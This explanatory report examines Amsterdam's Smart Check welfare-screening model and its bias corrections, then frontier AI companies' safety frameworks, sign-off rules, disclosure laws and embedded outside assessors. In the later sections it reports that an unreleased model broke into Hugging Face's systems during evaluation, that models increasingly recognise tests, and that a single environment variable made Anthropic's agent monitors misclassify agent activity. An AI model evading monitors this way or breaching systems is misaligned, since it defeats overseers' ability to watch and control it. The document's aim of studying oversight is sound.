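In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14 percent more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

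These comparisons use the measure of fairness that the city had chosen. Lighthouse Reports calculated several others for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
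| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By the measure in the last row, the same model was biased against Dutch applicants. The measures give different results because the groups differed. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had an application worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. When groups differ in this way, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

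The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. New York's hiring audits don't include this comparison.

### How reweighting works

To correct the bias, the team used reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others during training. Fairness toolkits often include it. The example below uses a textbook version and invented numbers.

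Suppose the city has 1,000 past investigations, 500 of people with a Western nationality and 500 of people with a non-Western one. Investigators found a problem in 200 of the Western cases (40 percent) and 300 of the non-Western ones (60 percent). If nationality had no connection with the outcome, each combination in the table would contain 250 cases. The weight for each case is

weight = expected cases ÷ actual cases

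| Past cases | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, no problem | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

Training adds up a penalty for every wrong prediction, and the weight multiplies that penalty. The penalty rises from 1 to 1.25 for overlooking a problem in a Western applicant's file and for wrongly suspecting a non-Western applicant. In the weighted data, 50 percent of cases in each group have problems.

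This matters even though nationality isn't one of the model's inputs. If non-Western applicants more often have several addresses on file, then having several addresses would predict problems in the original data partly because it is a proxy for nationality. The weights remove that part of the pattern. The model can still learn that people with several addresses have more problems if that is also true among people of the same nationality.

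Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions, and the correction worked on past applications. Lighthouse Reports confirmed that the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often. In the city's internal tests, it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

However, the difference between groups in the share of flags that were wrong became much larger. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting made this worse. The city did not notice the problem with parents because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had a related concern that a model could treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

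### The live pilot

Before the pilot, the city claimed in its register entry that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff did. The city's goals for the pilot were to detect more unlawful applications, reduce the proportion of false alarms, reduce bias, and make the screening easier to explain. The pilot ran for a few months between April and August 2023 (accounts differ on the dates), and its results could now lead to real investigations.

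The groups that the model wrongly flagged more often were the reverse of those in the first test:

| Who screened the applications | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | City made no correction |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 percent |

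Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly more likely than the old process to find applications that deserved investigation. The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. In the city's final evaluation, the model appeared to do better than the old process, with fewer false alarms. The bias analysis was inconclusive.

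The design of the pilot makes this disagreement hard to settle. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports wrote that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both accounts may be right, because according to the register, an employee checked each application after the model had flagged it. That check can catch a false alarm, but it doesn't show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model. The city could have tested this by having caseworkers screen a random half of the applications without seeing the scores.

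### Why the bias came back in another form

Reweighting is applied only during training. The model scores new applications using what it learned from old ones, and no step keeps the results equal across groups.

Suppose the corrected model flags people whose savings are close to the legal limit. In the old records, 30 of every 200 Dutch applicants and 30 of every 200 non-Dutch applicants had such savings and a valid application, so the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group and looked fair. The following summer, the Dutch figure rises to 40 of every 200, while the non-Dutch figure stays at 30. The same model now wrongly flags 20 percent of Dutch applicants and 15 percent of non-Dutch applicants. A correction can also go too far by making the model too sensitive to features common among Dutch applicants.

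No one has established which of these happened in Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the 0.56 cut-off was too low because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but the low one doesn't explain why they shifted towards Dutch applicants.

Chance may have contributed too. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22 percent more women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, about 15 percent of pilots this size would show a gap at least that large in either direction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the city would need about 6,000 applications. This may be why the city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

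De Koning had a reasonable case when he asked for about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications. But the extra evidence would have come from people applying for welfare, and the city would have investigated some of them needlessly.

### Who stopped it, and why he could

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot because the project was not certain to meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination. The team had known since the first bias tests that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct the bias.

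This condition required proof in the model's favor, so a lack of evidence ended the project. No pilot can meet a standard of certainty, and the caseworkers could not have met it either, but it made the decision easy.

The alderman also had a personal incentive to be careful, whereas a product manager who gets promoted for launches has nearly the opposite incentive. The national government had resigned in 2021 after the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud. The authorities had used an algorithm to help select suspects. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

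Pressure to stop was also growing. In October, the city executive replied to its Court of Audit in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023) and accepted a recommendation that the executive itself decide whether algorithms are fair. In early November, de Zwart formally advised the city to end Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure. Stopping was fairly easy because the caseworkers could take over the screening again. The city council agreed with the decision to stop the following April.

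### Whether the city should have built it at all

On a favourable reading, the assessment worked. The city set conditions, tested the model on a limited number of real cases, and stopped before full use. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but could not give an exact figure because existing staff had done much of the work. The projected savings would have covered this in under three months. If the only open question was whether the model worked, that was a reasonable amount to spend on finding out.

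The recipients and de Zwart were asking whether the city should use an algorithm at all to pick out welfare applicants for investigation. De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended responsible-AI tool and had still "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea." Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to work with residents in person. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and burdensome paperwork instead.

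*Automatically disadvantaged*, a Max Planck Society article on a study of what benefit recipients think of such systems, calls for vulnerable groups to take an active part in developing them. Amsterdam involved these groups but treated their refusal as advice on the design.

The critics have the better argument about timing. Almost everything the city needed to judge the recipients' main objection was available in March 2022, before the first bias tests, the reweighting and the pilot. Elected councillors could have voted then on whether to continue. Approval would have given the pilot a democratic mandate, and stopping would have saved whatever share of the €535,000 the city spent afterwards. Instead, the project ended over bias, which leaves open whether the city would use a model that passed the bias test. Bodaar has ruled out using AI on welfare applicants again, but he is an adviser and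 can't bind a future alderman.

Stopping Smart Check also left the caseworkers' bias in place, as Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out. By June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on that bias several times. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the alderman conceded that the city cannot prevent human bias and described a planned pilot that would add random checks to those that staff make on suspicion. Random checks could show how common problems are in each group, including among people nobody suspects. A few hundred random checks in 2019 would have given the city a better idea of how many problems there were to find, and some training data that did not depend on caseworkers' suspicions.

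## When frontier AI developers assess their models, and who signs

Amsterdam's alderman could stop Smart Check because the city had set a condition in advance and he had the power to enforce it. The largest AI companies have written conditions for their own models in documents called frontier safety frameworks. A company uses its framework to describe which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it must do before going further. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026).

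The frameworks cover only severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. The harm from the GPT-4o update occurred in separate conversations, so it would be hard to fit into that definition.

### From a threshold to a signature

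A company starts by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists thresholds first among the policies' shared features.

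Some thresholds are hard to define precisely. Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research has been reworded more than once since February 2026. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple over an ordinary period, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the same period would bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). No single test can measure this, so deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold partly requires judgement.

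Testers then check how close the model is. A model can improve between full assessments, so Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level. In simplified form:

alert threshold = dangerous score − expected gain before the next assessment

If a score of 80 on a test would be dangerous, models gain 5 points a month, and the next assessment is three months away, the alert should go off at 65. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not yet severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes this as an improvement.

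Test results are often ambiguous. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that ruling out the AI research threshold is becoming harder and takes more subjective judgement than the company would like. OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were, which is the safer way to handle doubt. Bengio and colleagues add that models now recognise tests more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

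If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards. Some, such as filters and monitoring, limit misuse, and others protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. A model at "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" also needs them during development.

Finally, staff write up the evidence, and someone accepts or refuses the remaining risk. The developer usually publishes a system card, which is a safety report on one model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses its models together and explains why it thinks their benefits justify the risks.

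### Who signs at the three companies

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about development and release. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company's case relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

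At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. An appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and allows the board to reverse a decision. A board committee oversees the process. According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

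Google DeepMind's framework gives the decision to an "appropriate governance function" without naming a post. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) adds that a Launch Review forum approves model releases. A separate council on advanced AI includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers |
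| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Launch Review forum, for releases |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust, if the case relies on competitors | Board, whose safety committee can delay a release | Framework names nobody |
| What the board sees | Decision, full report and staff criticism, after approval | Decisions that its committee oversees | Framework doesn't specify |

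Anthropic comes closest to having an accountable owner, because its policy names two posts and requires both to decide. But it has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. Anthropic's directors also have more power than the table shows, because any board can replace a chief executive. However, they would have to do so after the decision, when a release may already be under way. An outsider could not tell from Google DeepMind's framework who had accepted the risk of a particular Gemini model.

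OpenAI's arrangements may change soon. On August 18, 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

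On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite that removed this unconditional promise. Its main reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose their influence and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

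This reasoning depends on marginal risk, the difference one company makes:

marginal risk = risk with the company's models − risk without them

Suppose five developers sell equally capable models that together create a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. If one developer withdraws its model, most people who would have misused it switch to another, and the chance falls only to 1.9 percent. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points, and the five reports add up to only a quarter of the total. Each company can use its small figure to justify continuing, even though none of them would defend a 2 percent risk.

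Anthropic acknowledges this problem and promises to admit when a model's absolute risk is significant. It also requires its board and trust to approve any report in which marginal risk plays a major role. Google DeepMind also lets its reviewers consider whether competitors' models have weaker safeguards, but doesn't specify a higher level of approval for that argument.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead and has time to wait, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained catastrophic risk, in which case it must at least match them. Neither condition is met if even one close competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would then "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision to the people a pause would put at a disadvantage.

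Anthropic writes in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will strive towards its recommendations for the industry but cannot commit to following them on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi argues that Anthropic should be trying very hard to do at least what it recommends for the industry, and doubts that the policy will make it do so. Zvi also notes that Anthropic has promised only to "work towards" public outside review of its Risk Reports, which is weaker than promising the reviews.

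Anthropic has a good argument against one company pausing for a long time when several competitors are equally capable. The argument is less convincing against a delay of a few weeks, which would hardly let a competitor dominate the field. The old promise also let staff who wanted more time point to a rule, a benefit that the marginal-risk calculation leaves out. Now they have to persuade the chief executive that this particular case deserves an exception.

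### OpenAI's short pause over Astra

Six months later, a competitor did slow down. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had concluded this the night before. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first time the company had placed a model at that level.

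In between, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the models behaved as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

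So a threshold can change what a leading developer does, even under heavy competition. But OpenAI had just had a serious security incident and might have paused even without a framework.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critical post on the AI Alignment Forum, raises a different problem. Under OpenAI's framework, development at the Critical level should halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not published that standard, so even if it followed every step correctly, outsiders would not know why it was safe to resume. The post calls for companies to publish such criteria before a model reaches the threshold. Amsterdam did something similar with Smart Check.

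### Safety reports that came after the models

In 2025, several developers released models before publishing a safety report, or without one.

| Model | Public release | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

Google told TechCrunch that the March version of Gemini was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The first report was short, and Google published more detail later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international safety commitment it had signed in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks.

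OpenAI responded that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it was not a frontier model. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, added in May that the model had no new ways of interacting with users and was no more intelligent than o3, for which OpenAI had published a card. This is a reasonable argument about severe risks, but it lets the developer decide which of its models need a public report.

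Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching Grok 4 without documentation. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published no results until August.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months to test GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some o3 testers expected to have less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

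OpenAI's reply is fair for existing tests, which software can rerun in hours instead of weeks. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, and testers need the extra weeks to find those.

Strict deadlines can also make tests worse, so a short delay is justified if it improves the test and nobody releases the model in the meantime. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the work because staff got better at drawing out the model's full abilities. Some of the evaluations had still left out basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step, and so might have underestimated it. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months.

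### Late publication and late assessment

The 22-day gap between Gemini's release on March 25 and the report doesn't prove that the assessment was late. Google may have finished testing before the release and then spent three weeks writing and checking the report. It may equally have been running some tests while the public was already using the model.

| | Report out by launch day | Report out weeks later |
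|---|---|---|
| **Tests finished before the decision to launch** | Decision-makers and the public had the results | Only decision-makers had the results |
| **Tests finished after the decision** | Looks punctual, but the results came too late to matter | Nobody had the full results in time |

Outsiders can see a model's column but often not its row. The bottom left cell is the most misleading, because a developer can set a launch date, run the tests in the final week and publish a long system card on launch day. Critics who look only at publication dates would praise that developer and criticise one that tested carefully but took longer to write up its results.

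Late publication is still harmful. Until the report comes out, independent researchers can't check the developer's reasoning, and businesses that build on the model don't know its weaknesses. The delay also weakens the argument staff can make for postponing a launch when the results are bad, because outsiders won't see those results on launch day.

A system card could show whether the tests covered the released model if it gave the test dates and the exact version tested. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so a thorough assessment of an earlier version may not describe the one the public gets. Outside testers can't always solve this problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on confidential information.

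### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, made part of this practice a legal duty. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

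New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Amendments brought it close to California's law and removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a real launch gate.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
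| Safety framework | Publish it, review it every year, and publish major changes within 30 days | Publish it |
| Report on a new model | By the day of release | By the day of release |
| Serious safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the state within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

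SB 53 would make the excuses developers used in 2025 harder to use again. Calling a public release "experimental" would probably not exempt it, because the law exempts only access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The law also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so a company can't decide for itself that its model isn't one.

Developers published assessments promptly for some of the main models of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card on February 5, and on February 10 it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with a system card on February 5. It published its first finding about Astra while the model was still unreleased.

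The GPT-5.3-Codex report led the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to allege that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the safeguards as applying only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Outsiders could challenge OpenAI because it had published both the framework and the card. But companies write their own frameworks and can word them loosely, and neither state sets a minimum standard for the tests.

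### Models at work before release

These duties mostly depend on the date of public release, which made sense when a model could do little harm before then. Developers now use new models internally first, to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. Before its release, a model with access to internal systems could leak secrets, damage software or tamper with the evidence about its own safety.

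Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that the danger is real. In one, an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. Even a perfect system card on launch day could not have prevented this, because the harm happened before launch.

The other incident involved a model trained to work on tasks for a long time, which a limited number of staff were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

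This second case makes it harder to insist on a full assessment before internal use, because staff found the failures by using the model. A small, closely monitored trial can be part of the assessment, much like Amsterdam's pilot. The model should still pass some tests before it gets access to the internet or sensitive code, and developers should expand that access only as they gather more evidence that it is safe.

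The current frameworks only partly require this. If a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind must judge its remaining risk acceptable before releasing it outside the company, but not before using it internally. For risks from AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), the company must also make that judgement before "high-risk" internal use. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use in some cases, for models that get around human oversight.

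Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed in public. It may reach that conclusion well after it starts using the model. Suppose 500 copies of a model each complete 40 tasks a day, and the company recognises the greater risk on day 20. It could meet its deadline by publishing on day 50, when the copies would have completed a million tasks. Anthropic may well assess the model privately much sooner. Its next Risk Report must also review whether the decision to use the model was reasonable, which is useful for learning from a mistake but comes too late to prevent it.

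Practice also varied in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). One respondent reported that, before broad internal use, outsiders had finished testing for cyberattacks, scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) and awareness of being tested. Another reported that outside safety tests ended only after broad internal use had begun.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to send the state a summary of any assessments of that risk, by default every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. Brundage and colleagues want outside audits to cover internal use too, since a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

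In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier checkpoint, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. If developers adopt the idea, each system card could list when the run got approval, when staff began using the model widely, when the tests ended, who signed, and when the public got access. Readers could then see whether the assessment came before the decisions it was meant to inform.

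## Outside assessors inside frontier AI companies

A developer's records show when it tested a model, when staff began using it and who accepted the risk. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the company's account of all three. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and by mid-November both companies had arrangements with embedded assessors. The arrangements differ in what the assessors can look at, whom they can talk to and what they can publish, but in all of them the company still decides what happens to the model.

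### What a tester with only model access misses

Outside testers usually work through an API, which lets them send prompts to a model and get answers back. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this access tells testers little about how the developer itself uses the model, including what tasks the model gets, what it has permission to do, and whether anybody is watching.

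In March 2026, a staff member at the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The monitoring software has to identify which activity comes from those agents. The tester found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone with only API access would not have found it by prompting the model, because the flaw was in the monitoring software.

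Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in this argument. But the Hugging Face incident supports the argument, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing.

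Being on site also makes it easier to ask follow-up questions, but it does not guarantee full access. After the incident, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They asked how staff had compiled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first one had gaps. However, they could not send prompts to the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

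Companies worry that assessors will carry away secrets. Charnock and colleagues argue that deep access can be safer on site than over the internet, where a thief could steal an evaluator's login. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room and can read a bank's systems but not change them. An assessor can also agree to stay away from competitors for a while after the job, whereas an employee may be able to join one directly. US law similarly makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work from banks they have supervised.

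### What the two sides have to agree on first

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions to settle before an assessment begins: which systems are under review, what sources of information are used, how long the assessment lasts, when it happens, what legal terms apply, what becomes public, and who is told about serious problems.

They want assessors to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and any misalignment in the models. Assessors should get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refuses a request should explain why.

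On timing, they recommend continuous assessment. A simple calculation shows the advantage. Suppose an assessor visits for four weeks a year and a monitoring fault lasts two weeks before an update happens to remove it. If the fault could begin at any time, the chance that it overlaps with the visit at all is

(4 + 2) ÷ 52 ≈ 12 percent

An assessor who is always on site will be present while a fault exists, though they may still miss it. A company that knows the date of a visit can also fix or hide problems beforehand.

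The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad, and the assessor would tell readers whether the removals affect the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Offering these clauses seems a mistake, even to reassure nervous companies. Some New York employers paid for audits of their hiring software and then declined to publish them, and an exit clause would give AI developers a contractual right to do much the same.

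A named senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body and, if that failed, to a government agency. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. The assessor would still have no power to block a launch.

### How the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI differ

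Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The company's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited publication rights.

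OpenAI chose four assessors and gave each a separate job, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16.

| Assessor and company | Team or duration | What they examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | The company's risks and its safety practices | Conclusions without a veto, after narrow redactions |
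| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its tests missed | Its findings, after redactions |
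| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team that studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay makes sense when a report describes an unfixed security hole, but a long one could hold back a finding until the model is already in use.

Altman promised "employee-like access" on September 12. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards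 exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, which OpenAI arranged voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised. That seems right, though the pilot can still be worth having.

The rules on conversations are the most restrictive. OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak with Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

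Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that staff regularly switch off a monitor to save time. The assessors can report this if they find it in the logs, but if the practice leaves no record, they depend on OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself. The rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, which an outsider may well pick up in three weeks. But it works least well for informal habits, which are among the things an assessor has to be on site to learn about.

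Transluce's agreement has a different gap. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about such models, even though risks from internal use are one of the main reasons for embedding assessors. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI's management, will receive the complete findings. Transluce is also allowed to report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

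### What the assessors have found so far

The assessments under OpenAI's November agreements are too recent to have produced reports, so nearly all the published findings come from METR's earlier work. The clearest changes have been to documents.

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) writes that Anthropic revised its report during the process and that METR revised its review. METR also thought the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. METR later examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) then issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match.

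METR also assessed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Except in cases the report notes, none of the companies removed anything important to METR's conclusions from the public version.

The largest study came out on November 5, 2026. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team looked at Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively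 estimated that help from AI explained about 80 percent of the increase. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one.

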